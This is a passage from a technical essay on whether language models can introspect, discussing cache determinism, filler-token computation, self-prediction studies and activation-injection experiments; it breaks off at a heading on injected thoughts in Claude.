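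The distinction also affects what people can reasonably demand of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) requires that a test's correct answers depend on features of the hidden states that are "not recoverable from the input alone". No state of an unmodified model meets this requirement if the recovery may use the weights and unlimited computation, but some might if the recovery has to be feasible for a limited reader.

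Usable information is defined by the best rule in $\mathcal V$, and a trained model may not contain that rule. Training does push in the right direction, though. Monea and colleagues split the training signal at position $i$ into two parts:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal L\;\propto\;\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the error in predicting the token after position $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the weights as the model uses them at that position. The first term improves the immediate prediction. The second adjusts the same computation so that its keys and values reduce errors at later positions. Training therefore directly pushes a transformer to leave useful intermediate results in the cache, even when they don't help predict the next token.

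### Computation stored behind a row of dots

If later tokens benefit from computation finished at earlier positions, extra positions should help a model even when they hold meaningless tokens. Researchers test this by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between a question and its answer, while preventing the model from writing out any reasoning. The filler contains no information about the problem, but its positions can attend to the question, and the answer's position can attend to the filler.

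In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman recount early tests in which the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler. They suspected that the obstacle was training, not the design of transformers, so they trained a small Llama model with four layers and 34 million weights on a task that suits parallel work. The model is given a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. A list of twelve strings contains 66 pairs and 220 triples.

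Each dot's position can add up one pair in one layer and look for a matching third string in the next. The answer's position then only has to check whether any dot found a match. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when the training data also included written solutions whose steps could all run in parallel. Ordinary step-by-step solutions, where later steps depend on earlier results, weren't enough.

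Dots make the computation wider but not deeper. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with any reasonable number of dots can still solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve if it can be as wide as needed. Most computer scientists believe this class excludes some simple-sounding problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Written reasoning can go further, because each written token starts again from the first layer.

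More recent models benefit from filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 907 fairly easy competition problems and made it answer immediately. Inserting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Accuracy was 50% with dots and 51% with dummy Latin text. On generated arithmetic problems, inserting the numbers from 1 to 100 raised accuracy from 47% to 59%.

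Repeating the problem worked about as well for the strongest models and better for weaker ones. Repetition may help because, under the causal rule, every word of the second copy can draw on the whole of the first, while the early words of the first copy can't draw on the end of the problem.

The gains depend on the model and the task. Greenblatt found no reliable effect of filler on arithmetic in GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek V3. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 53% to 68% with ten copies of the problem, but fell to 32% with filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for a 235-billion-weight Qwen model. Every kind of filler helped the model count variables, but none helped with arithmetic. On multiplication, where its accuracy was already about 90%, Fibonacci numbers helped slightly, while lists of animals or fruits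 reduced accuracy to almost zero.

An accuracy gain alone doesn't show that the filler positions store anything about the problem. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using tasks with known intermediate values, such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on adding a number to a remembered fact. Filler before the question had no effect. The causal rule predicts this because, as a commenter on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explains, filler at the start of a prompt can't attend to the question.

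Brauer and colleagues then read the residual vectors at the filler positions with the logit lens, which converts a vector from an earlier layer into token scores the same way the model converts its final one. In the two-fact sums, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the error came from the late addition step rather than from retrieval.

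To test whether the answer depends on these states, they took 500 pairs of questions that asked the model to add the same number to different facts, and copied the cache entries at 100 dots from one question's run (the donor) into the other's. The visible text stayed the same. In the receiving run, the donor's answer rose from about 96th place among the candidate tokens to 11th, and the model gave it in 13% of cases. On the systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th, and the model gave it in 6% of cases. The receiving question's own entries were still in the cache, which may be why the model rarely gave the donor's answer.

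The cache entries for the dots add no information, since anyone with the text and the weights can recompute them. They still make the answer much more accurate on some tasks, because the model has already looked up the facts or solved the first equation at other positions. If a program deleted the entries and rebuilt them before the answer, the gain would return. It also makes no difference who supplies the filler. In a later model, Kimi K2.5, accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46% in the runs where the model itself wrote 25 numbers as filler.

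The computation over the dots also follows the depth rule. Brauer and colleagues compared the order in which the intermediate values of the equations appeared with filler and with written reasoning. With filler, the values formed at increasing depth, in the same order as in a single pass without filler, but spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

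### Designs that store less

Designers can partly choose what the program keeps. Monea and colleagues suspected that predicting the next word and preparing material for later words compete for room in the same vector, so they gave each job its own stream. Their model runs an additional step after every token. The token's own step writes keys and values that stay in the cache, while the additional step produces the prediction and writes entries that are dropped after 64 positions. With 1.6 billion weights, this model matched a standard one after training on 2.6 times fewer tokens. When they kept the prediction entries permanently, the cache nearly doubled in size and the model did slightly worse.

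*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) goes further, with a prediction stream that writes no keys or values. Later tokens in such a model can't read any layer of the computation that produced the word probabilities. They can still read the state that this computation started from, and a program with the text and weights can rerun all of it. So two models could be equally recomputable from outside but differ in how much of their earlier processing later tokens can read.

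### The dispute over access

Janus, whose post Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarised for their model, supports the case for access by counting the routes that information can take through the network. If information has to travel $n$ positions to the right and $m$ layers up from the layer where a later position first can read it, it passes through $m+1$ attention blocks and can move any distance to the right in each. The number of routes is

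$$\binom{m+n}{m}$$

Information can take more than $10^{30}$ paths across 100 positions from the bottom to the top of a 34-layer model. Janus concludes only that the architecture permits introspection on past processing, and leaves open how much models use it.

The conclusion is right in a limited sense, because a causal path from the earlier states to the later report does exist. But the number of routes is weaker evidence than it seems. No route passes through more than 34 layers, and all of them deliver mixtures of the same stored vectors. Having many routes might help a model combine what it reads, but it doesn't recover the hidden units or the final probabilities.

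In forum discussions, others have argued more simply against the idea that a model can only guess why it wrote its earlier messages. They accept that the cache is purely an optimisation and that the input determines it, but say this is as true in the middle of a sentence as between messages. In both cases, the next position reads the keys and values of everything before it, and the program could have rebuilt them a moment earlier. They conclude that there is as much continuity between messages as between tokens.

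That argument seems correct. If someone continues a conversation after a month away, the model will be in the state it would have been in without the break, provided that the provider supplies the same tokens and hasn't replaced the weights. But the argument doesn't establish how much continuity there is. A person who thinks a model loses its thoughts between messages can accept that the break makes no difference and conclude that the model also loses them between words.

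Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* set off a dispute about the feed-forward blocks. In the discussion under the post, Lunt imagined a very wide block that computes a cure for cancer in its hidden units but loses it when compressing the result. At the next word, the block might compute the cure again and this time include it in its output, without any benefit from the first computation. Commenters objected that later positions can read the outputs of earlier blocks, and that a block's input determines its hidden units, so no information disappears.

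Both sides are describing the same network, and Lunt's narrower claim is still correct: later tokens can't read the hidden units and may have to repeat work. The loss is probably small, because a feed-forward block is only one or two steps deep and training favors blocks that pass on whatever helps later predictions. Repeating the work is a little harder than the commenters suggested, though, because the vector that enters the block already includes the current layer's attention output. The cache holds projections of the vectors before and after this one, but not of this one itself, so a later position would have to approximate the attention step as well.

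A similar exchange concerned Comsa and Shanahan's discussion of a model that describes how it wrote a poem. A forum writer remarked that the description couldn't be introspective by their definition, because the state behind a finished poem is gone forever, apart from clues in the words. A commenter replied that the tokens determine all of those states, so the network reproduces them whenever it processes the poem, and added that human mental states also vanish and leave only traces. The writer then retracted the remark as false for transformers that use a cache, but noted that the states do change if the text exceeds the model's context window and its beginning is dropped.

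### Is a recomputable state a memory?

A program's ability to recompute the cached states doesn't rule them out as memories, though people who call the cache only a speed-up often infer that it does. If a student copies passages from a library book into a notebook, the notebook adds no information to what the library has, and the student could burn it and copy the passages again, but it is still a record. The cache is closer to a notebook of worked solutions, where the exercises and the rules of arithmetic determine every line, and which is useful only because it saves doing the work again.

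Human memory also includes facts that were never uncertain and that anyone can work out, as when someone knows by heart that 17 × 17 = 289.

The sceptic is right, more narrowly, that the cache can't hold a private choice that the text and the weights leave open. Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number between 1 and 100, keep it secret and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". If the network computes a number while processing the request, it will compute the same one every time it processes those tokens, because randomness affects only the choice of output tokens. But it may not compute a number at all, in which case the cache doesn't contain one. Later positions can still produce a plausible answer to each guess separately, so the model can reply "lower" to 60 and then "higher" to 70.

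Whether a rebuilt cache is the same memory or a replica is harder to settle. If the server keeps the cache after the model writes a poem, the model's later description of the poem uses the numbers computed during the writing. If the server clears the cache and rebuilds it, the description uses equal numbers from a second calculation, which only the tokens connect to the first. The rebuilt cache is a perfect reconstruction rather than memory if remembering requires an unbroken causal chain of stored traces, but there is no difference between the two cases if a state is the pattern of numbers, wherever they came from.

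We can't tell from the model's replies which of these views is right. In exact arithmetic, the later layers receive the same numbers whether the server keeps the cache entries or rebuilds them, so the probability of any given reply, such as "I remember writing that line" or "I'm only guessing", is the same either way. A server can also keep the entries for the beginning of a conversation and rebuild the rest, so that a single attention average draws on both. On the causal-chain view, the model would then be remembering its first replies and reconstructing its later ones in the same step, with the same arithmetic.

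## What determinism means for reports about ordinary earlier states

Suppose a model has written "The kettle is on the stove" and then reports, correctly, that it nearly wrote "hob". If nobody altered its vectors or its cache, the report concerns an ordinary state, which the text and the weights determine completely. Anyone with the text, the weights and enough computing power could therefore have written the same report. Whether that means the report isn't introspective depends on the definition of introspection, and researchers use several that lead to different conclusions.

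### What the definitions require

Under Comsa and Shanahan's definition, which is the most permissive, a self-report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a suitable causal process connects the state to the report. A state that is completely determined by the text can still cause a report. The sun's position and a sundial's design completely determine where the shadow falls, and the shadow can still cause someone to leave for lunch. Likewise, the cache entries for the last "the" can cause the model to write "hob" in its report, even though a program could have recomputed those entries from the text.

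This definition also includes cases where the causal process runs through the visible words. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare these to a case where an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then report a fever correctly, and the fever caused the report, but nobody would call it introspection. They propose that introspection must yield information about an internal state more reliably than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation.

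Because this definition takes the amount of computation into account, it also applies under determinism. A third party might be able to derive the state in principle, but that doesn't matter if doing so takes too much computation. It does matter who the third party is, since an outsider who has the weights can run the same model on the same question, with the same amount of computation, and get the same answer.

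*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection by comparing what a model reports with what its training data implies. A model M1 accesses a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" probably doesn't count as introspection, because the developers are likely to have put it in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" might count, if the training data contained no feedback on the model's arithmetic.

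The facts in this definition can depend entirely on the text and the weights. But determinism is a problem for a strict reading of the definition, because training is also a computation. The data, the training program and its random numbers together determine the weights, so a reader with unlimited computing power could derive any fact about the model from them. "Cannot be derived" therefore has to mean that no reader with a feasible amount of computing power could derive the fact from the data, and the comparison with M2 tests only that.

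Lindsey's internality condition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also adopts, excludes influence through the words the model has already produced. Determinism allows for influence inside the network, because later positions read the cache, but it makes that influence hard to demonstrate. If an earlier state influences the description, a different state should lead to a different description, but the same text and weights always produce the same ordinary state. Changing the text can change the state, but then the model may be responding only to the new words. Separating the two routes requires an activation intervention, which changes the state without changing the text.

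### A condition that no ordinary state can meet

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel state their requirement in terms of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. They consider experiments that run a text $t$ through a model, record the hidden states $h(t)$ and compute a label from them, $y=g(h(t))$, such as which side of a dividing line the state falls on. The model then has to predict the label. They say the task tests privileged access only if $I(t;y)$ is low while $I(h(t);y)$ is high.

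For an unmodified model with fixed weights, no label satisfies this. The hidden state is a function of the text, and the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that processing a signal can't increase its information about anything else:

$$I(h(t);y)\le I(t;y)$$

So the right-hand side can't be low while the left-hand side is high. For a label that an experimenter computes from the state, the two are in fact equal, because the text and the state each leave no uncertainty about it:

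$$I(t;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid t)=H(y)=H(y)-H(y\mid h(t))=I(h(t);y)$$

In the toy model, suppose the text is either (1, 3) or (5, 3) with equal probability, and the label records whether B's second-layer value is above 2.25. The two possible values are 2 and 2.5, so the label carries one bit. Both the state and the text provide that bit, since anyone can compute the value from the text as $\tfrac18A+\tfrac58B$.

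Singh and colleagues also use the data processing inequality to argue that hidden states contain no information about the text that isn't in the text itself. They conclude that privileged access must concern the interaction between text and weights. But the weights are fixed in a test of a single model, so the interaction is also a function of the text.

Their condition makes sense if we read it as a claim about usable information. They have in mind an outside learner who sees only the text and cannot run the model on it. If $\mathcal V$ is the set of prediction rules available to this learner, the condition requires that $I_{\mathcal V}(t\to y)$ be low and $I_{\mathcal V}(h(t)\to y)$ be high, and ordinary states can meet it. In the toy example, a learner restricted to the last position gets nothing from the token there, which is 3 in both texts, but gets the whole bit from the second-layer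 value at that position.

On this interpretation, privileged access is relative to a reader. If a simple classifier can predict the label from the text, the label isn't privileged with respect to that classifier or any stronger one. If the classifier fails, a stronger reader might still succeed. So these experiments can refute a claim of privileged access much more easily than they can establish one. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its definition, under which an observer with only the input and output texts cannot "reliably" recover the quantity, while the model can because its internal states encode it.

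### Labels drawn from a model's own activations

In neurofeedback, people learn to regulate a signal from their own brain by watching it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025) adapts this technique to language models. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues used short first-person descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They gave each description one of two labels based on the model's hidden state. Some labels came from a classifier trained on the states to detect ethical violations, and others came from principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. The model read a series of labeled sentences and then had to label a new one. It often succeeded, which the researchers took as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

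Singh and colleagues tested whether the words alone were enough to predict the principal-component labels. They trained linear classifiers on the average of each sentence's layer-0 vectors, which come from the lookup table before any attention. With the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or outperformed Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights.

For the ethics labels, the researchers shuffled the human judgements before training the classifier on the hidden states. The classifier then picked out an arbitrary direction in the states, unrelated to right and wrong. A model that could read its own states could in principle still predict the classifier's labels perfectly, but accuracy dropped close to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

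For the labels it covers, the classifier result shows that a correct answer is no evidence of access, because even a weak classifier can get it from the words. The shuffled labels are harder to interpret. The smaller Llama has 4,096 numbers in each vector and was given at most 499 examples, far too few to determine an arbitrary direction. A model might therefore fail to find the direction even if it could read its states quite well. The experiment does show that the original success depended on the meaning of the sentences.

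A second study, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), used a less obvious label. It gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as "George Auriol worked in London" (the dataset's answer is Paris), followed by a question on the same point. It measured how strongly the true and false answers each appeared in the hidden states, sorted the measurements into three groups, and had the model predict the group from 30 labelled examples.

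Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the layer-0 vectors of just two names. The classifiers never saw the question, or any sign that the prompt contained a falsehood. On a test set where guessing gives 33%, the accuracies were:

| What the label measures | Model's own prediction | Classifier given subject and false answer | Classifier given true and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
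| Llama 3 70B, strength of true answer | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, strength of false answer | 39% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of true answer | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of false answer | 41% | 50% | 48% |

They suspect that the classifiers pick up something as simple as how common a name is, because models tend to retain what they have learned about famous people and places. The comparison slightly favors the classifiers, since they were trained on about 450 examples, but it shows that the label can largely be predicted from two names.

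Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also added a vector for the false answer to the model's states and found that its predictions shifted accordingly. Singh and colleagues reply that they would expect this shift if the model computes its prediction from the names, since the added vector disturbs that computation too.

One way to remove such clues is to hold the words constant. Aoki and colleagues told models to maximise a score while repeating one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a classifier read the hidden states behind the sentence and returned a score from 0 to 100. The prompt didn't explain the score. The classifier rewarded, for example, positive sentiment in one condition and negative sentiment in another. In a third condition, the scores were random.

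Across four models and three datasets, the rewarded direction made a statistically significant difference in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent. In the sentiment tests, measured positivity rose over the turns in all three conditions, including the one that penalised it.

This was a test of control, which is probably harder than reporting. Greedy decoding made the models deterministic, so only the growing record of sentences and scores could make the state behind the sentence at turn 20 differ from the state at turn 1. To control its state, a model would have to find, during the conversation, a way to turn that record into a more rewarding state.

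### Models that predict their own answers

The best evidence for privileged access without any tampering concerns facts that the text and the weights determine. With greedy decoding, a model's answer to a given prompt is always the same. Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can say something about that answer without first producing it. They quoted a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the model's hypothetical reply. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They also asked whether the reply would be an even number, or whether it would favour the choice that makes more money. The model wasn't allowed to write out any reasoning.

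Untrained models did about as well as always giving the most common answer would. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on new kinds of prompts. To test whether this was more than pattern-learning, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

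They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about how the model would reply to a hypothetical prompt. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept describing the old behaviour.

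GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage (0.8 percentage points). No model beat the simple baseline on properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% versus 74.5%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model's lower layers would compute how it would respond to the quoted prompt, and its upper layers would extract the second character. This would explain the failures on long replies, because a single pass can't generate a whole film review.

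If that is right, the experiment shows something important about determinism but little about memory. The text and the weights can fully determine an answer, and the model can still be better able than others to give it, because it already has the machinery that produces the behaviour. But the model has not answered the quoted prompt before in that conversation, so no earlier state is involved. The same could happen with "hob". Asked what else it nearly wrote, a model might process "The kettle is on the" again at the positions after the question, without using anything the first pass left behind about the runner-up, and its answer would be just as accurate.

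Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would satisfy privileged access, but they don't regard it as introspection in a strong sense, which they think requires a second-order computation in which the model represents its own state as a state. They point out that a model also reads its hidden states when it classifies the sentiment of a review, and nobody calls that introspection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a different criterion, that making a decision and reporting on it share computational structure inside the network. Self-simulation would seem to meet this criterion, because the same components would produce both the behaviour and the prediction. Neither proposal conflicts with determinism, since both concern how the model produces the report.

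### An advantage, or just a resemblance?

A model might predict itself better than another model does simply because the other model is a different kind of system. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection to Binder and colleagues in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and design a test that takes it into account.

They used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights, including pairs that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. For two sentences that differ in grammaticality, they measured a model's preference directly, from the probabilities it assigns:

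$$\Delta\text{Direct}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

They then asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated its preference between the two answers in the same way, calling this $\Delta\text{Meta}$. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's $\Delta\text{Meta}$ should match its own $\Delta\text{Direct}$ better than it matches a near-twin's.

It didn't. On the 294 sentence pairs about which the models disagreed most, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones, but once Song, Mahowald and Hu took similarity into account, being the same model gave no further advantage. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, had the same outcome. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings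 of words.

This result doesn't directly contradict Binder's, because these models weren't trained to predict their own behaviour. It does weaken the case that the gap between Llama and GPT-4o comes entirely from introspection, although the experiment with changed behaviour is harder to explain by resemblance.

The measured quantity is also especially hard to report, because the probability of a sentence combines the outputs of the last layer at every token, and the program discards those outputs. The direct measurement came from a separate run, without the question in front of the sentences, so the states in the two runs were different. A model could do badly on this test and still make good use of what its cache contains.

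Song, Lederman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on temperature. Comsa and Shanahan had described a model that wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged, apparently correctly, whether its temperature setting was high or low. Temperature belongs to the sampling program and never enters the network, so the model can only infer it from the words that came out.

Even so, a model could have an advantage in this inference, because it can judge how surprising each word was by its own standards. For example, the two-to-one odds between "stove" and "hob" fall to about 1.4 to one at a temperature of 2. Someone who knows the original odds can estimate the temperature from a long enough text more accurately than someone who has to guess them.

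The four GPT and Gemini models that Song, Lederman and colleagues studied showed no sign of using such an advantage. The researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked the models for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low temperature after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance when they judged sentences generated at clearly low or high temperatures, and they judged their own sentences no better than other models did.

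Models with special training may do better. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report low-level signals inside their own networks, but takes no position on whether ordinary pretrained models have privileged access. To test for such access, it suggests training a different model to predict the same responses, much as Binder and colleagues did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed, which seems fair.

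### Did the model write the word?

Developers sometimes insert words into a model's reply. Suppose a reply contains "The kettle is on the stove", and the user asks the model whether it wrote "stove" or a developer inserted it.

With the same tokens, the cache entries are the same in both cases, so the model says "I wrote it" with the same probability, $r$, whether or not it did. Take a set of conversations with exactly this text, in half of which the model sampled the word and in half of which a developer inserted it. The model's accuracy is

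$$\tfrac12 r+\tfrac12(1-r)=\tfrac12$$

whatever $r$ is. Better training won't help, and neither will a larger cache.

Models can still do better than chance across different texts, because inserted words often fit badly. Suppose developers insert the final word in 10% of conversations and tend to choose slightly strange ones. We can then calculate how likely an insertion is from the word alone (the probabilities here are invented):

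| Final word | Probability if the model chose it | Probability if a developer chose it | Chance that it was inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1% |
| hob | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2% |
| piano | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 92% |

So a model can at most judge how well the word fits what it would have said. It will sometimes deny producing a poorly fitting word, such as "piano", that it did sample, and it will say that it produced an inserted word that fits well.

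Judging the fit might itself involve self-access. The first column depends on the model's own weights, and the cache may contain some trace of what the model expected before the word appeared. Another model would have to substitute its own expectations. A model could therefore have privileged access to whether "piano" surprised it without having any access to who typed it. Lindsey's experiment with the inserted word "bread" uses an activation intervention to examine how models make this judgement.

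Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, builds a general argument on cases like this. Following the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, she holds that genuine introspection is immune to error through misidentification. If I am aware of a pain by introspection, I can't be right about the pain and wrong about whose it is. She argues that language models lack this immunity because they base their self-reports on public text, which would support a judgement about another system equally well.

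She is right about authorship. A model that finds another system's sentence in its own turn may explain what it meant by it. But the argument doesn't extend so easily to the states in the cache. Even when a developer inserts "stove", the model's own layers compute the entries for that word, unless a program loads a cache from elsewhere. If the model uses its own entries to report that the word was unexpected, it can be wrong about how unexpected it was, but it can't be mistaking another system's surprise for its own. The objection therefore has more force against reports of the form "I wrote this because ..." than against reports about how the model processed the text.

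### A number that nobody has written down

When a user asks for a secret number between 1 and 100, the model may reply "I've picked one." Has it?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds discuss a version of this in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using a game of twenty questions in which the model is the player who thinks of an object. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its earlier answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. They conclude that the model never committed to an object and is better thought of as having a set of candidates, which each new answer narrows.

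For a choice to be stored, the cache after "I've picked one" would have to represent one particular number, and the model's answers to all later questions would have to depend on that representation. The number would also have to be the same each time the model processed that exact text.

Determinism makes it easy to test whether a model has stored a choice of number when it outputs "I've picked one." An experimenter can save the conversation at that point and continue it from the same state as many times as necessary, which nobody can do with a person. The simplest test is to ask for the number each time. If the answer is 37 in some runs and 62 in others, no stored choice controls it, and the sampling program in effect chooses the number when the answer is generated.

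We can also ask different questions in different continuations. Suppose the model has not chosen a number and answers each guess as if every number from 1 to 100 were equally likely. It will say "lower" to a guess of 60 with probability 0.59, and "higher" to a guess of 70 with probability 0.30. If we put each guess in a separate continuation, the two answers will contradict each other in about 18% of pairs (0.59 × 0.30). If the model had stored a number and answered reliably, they would never contradict each other. The guesses need separate continuations because within a single conversation the model can read its earlier answers and stay consistent with them, so consistent answers there are only weak evidence of a stored number.

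Passing these tests wouldn't be conclusive either, because different processes can produce identical answers. A model that outputs 37 every time may have stored 37 when it reported picking a number, or it may have a strong bias toward 37 and recompute it whenever a question requires it.

To tell them apart, researchers would have to look at the cache entries. They could take two conversations in which the model reliably reveals different numbers, copy the entries for "I've picked one" from one conversation to the other, and check whether the answers to every kind of question change together. Brauer and colleagues copied the entries for rows of dots in this way, but their models had a problem to solve, whereas a model asked to pick any number has no obvious reason to settle on one before it has to say it.

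Many current models avoid the difficulty by writing out private reasoning before they reply. If the reasoning includes "I'll go with 62", the choice is in the token prefix, and later positions can attend to it like any other text. If the provider removes the reasoning before the next turn, the number is removed too, though any influence it had on the visible reply remains.

### The case against expecting introspection

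More generally, sceptics doubt that models introspect because nothing in their training seems to require it. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote. A good model of those people helps with that, but it is hard to see why a good model of itself would. Later training rewards replies that users like, or solutions that a program can check. A model can notice a mistake in its own proof by rereading it, just as it would check someone else's.

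A second argument is that even if training did produce one introspective skill, we shouldn't expect a general ability to come with it. Attention heads learn to fetch particular kinds of information, so we have no reason to expect a head that fetches signs of uncertainty, for example, to fetch anything else. A model's fluent talk about its inner life isn't evidence of a general ability, because the training data is full of people describing theirs.

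Determinism helps the sceptics in one respect. Whenever a model correctly reports an ordinary state, that state can be inferred from the text, so the report can in principle always be explained without self-access. But the inference may be very long. To work out from the text alone that a particular model nearly wrote "hob", rather than "cooker" or "range", a reader may have to repeat much of that model's computation. If the explanation requires the model to repeat its own computation, as in self-simulation, it is not much of an alternative to access.

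It is less clear than sceptics suggest that training gives models no incentive to detect their own earlier states. Training pushes models to leave information in the cache that later positions can use. This information is mostly about the text, but it may include how certain the model was or which continuation it was preparing. When models train on their own attempts at hard problems, it could also help them to detect that an earlier step was a guess, which the written step may not show. None of this is evidence that models do detect such states.

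The evidence so far favours them on scope. After Binder's models learned to predict their own short answers, they were given a broader test of self-knowledge. They improved on one closely related task, which involved predicting tokens, but showed no consistent improvement on the rest.

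## Activation interventions create states that the text does not imply

A correct report of "hob" doesn't show whether the model read a trace in the cache or worked the word out again, because both routes give the same answer for an ordinary state. To distinguish them, experimenters change a model's internal vectors while it runs and leave the text alone. The report should then change if the model reads the altered states and stay the same if it relies on the text.

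### One changed number in the toy model

In the toy model with the text A = 1, B = 3, A's number is 1.5 after the first layer. If an experimenter adds 2 to it at that point, A enters the second layer with 3.5 and caches 1.75 instead of 0.75. A's first-layer value stays at 0.5 because the program had already stored it.

No first token produces the cached pair (0.5, 1.75). A first token with value $a$ produces cached values of $0.5a$ and then $0.75a$, so the second is always 1.5 times the first. A first cached value of 0.5 requires $a = 1$, but a second cached value of 1.75 requires $a = 7/3$.

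The change also outlasts the intervention. If C = 5 comes next and the experimenter leaves it alone, C still averages 1.75 with the other two values in the second layer. If a program deletes the cache first and runs 1 and 3 through the weights again, the change is gone:

| | Ordinary run | 2 added to A | Cache then rebuilt from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's cached value, first layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
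| A's cached value, second layer | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| B's cached value, second layer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C's number after the second layer | 8.5 | 8.83 | 8.5 |

The proof that the text and weights determine the cache assumes that nobody alters a vector during the run. If someone does alter one, the cache can contain information that is not in the text or the weights. Suppose the experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether to add the 2. Someone who knows the text and weights still has one bit of uncertainty about the cache. If the experimenter instead picks one of nine vectors at random, the uncertainty is $\log_2 9\approx 3.17$ bits.

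Such experiments therefore meet the condition for privileged access, which no ordinary state could meet. Information about whether the coin came up heads is only in the hidden states, not in the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who set that condition in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that a test with injected vectors satisfies it by construction.

### Rebuilding the cache as a test

The last column of the table suggests an experiment. An experimenter alters a model's states while it processes the first part of a conversation, then stops altering them and asks the model whether it notices anything. The experimenter then deletes the cache, rebuilds it from the same tokens without the alteration, and asks again. If the report came from the altered entries, it should disappear. If it remains, either the model inferred the answer from the text or it gives the same report whether or not its states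 were altered.

In exact arithmetic, the result of the second half is known in advance, because the rebuilt cache is the one that a run without any intervention would have produced from the same tokens. A control run on an identical transcript can therefore replace it. The transcript must be identical because a model that writes while someone is altering its states may drift towards the injected topic. If the model writes something else in the control run, the comparison can't separate the effect of the altered states from the effect of the different words.

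Pearson-Vogel and colleagues effectively ran this test by writing their transcript in advance and comparing an altered cache with a clean one. Other researchers have restored only selected parts of the computation to their clean values, and their results appear below.

### Injected thoughts in Claude

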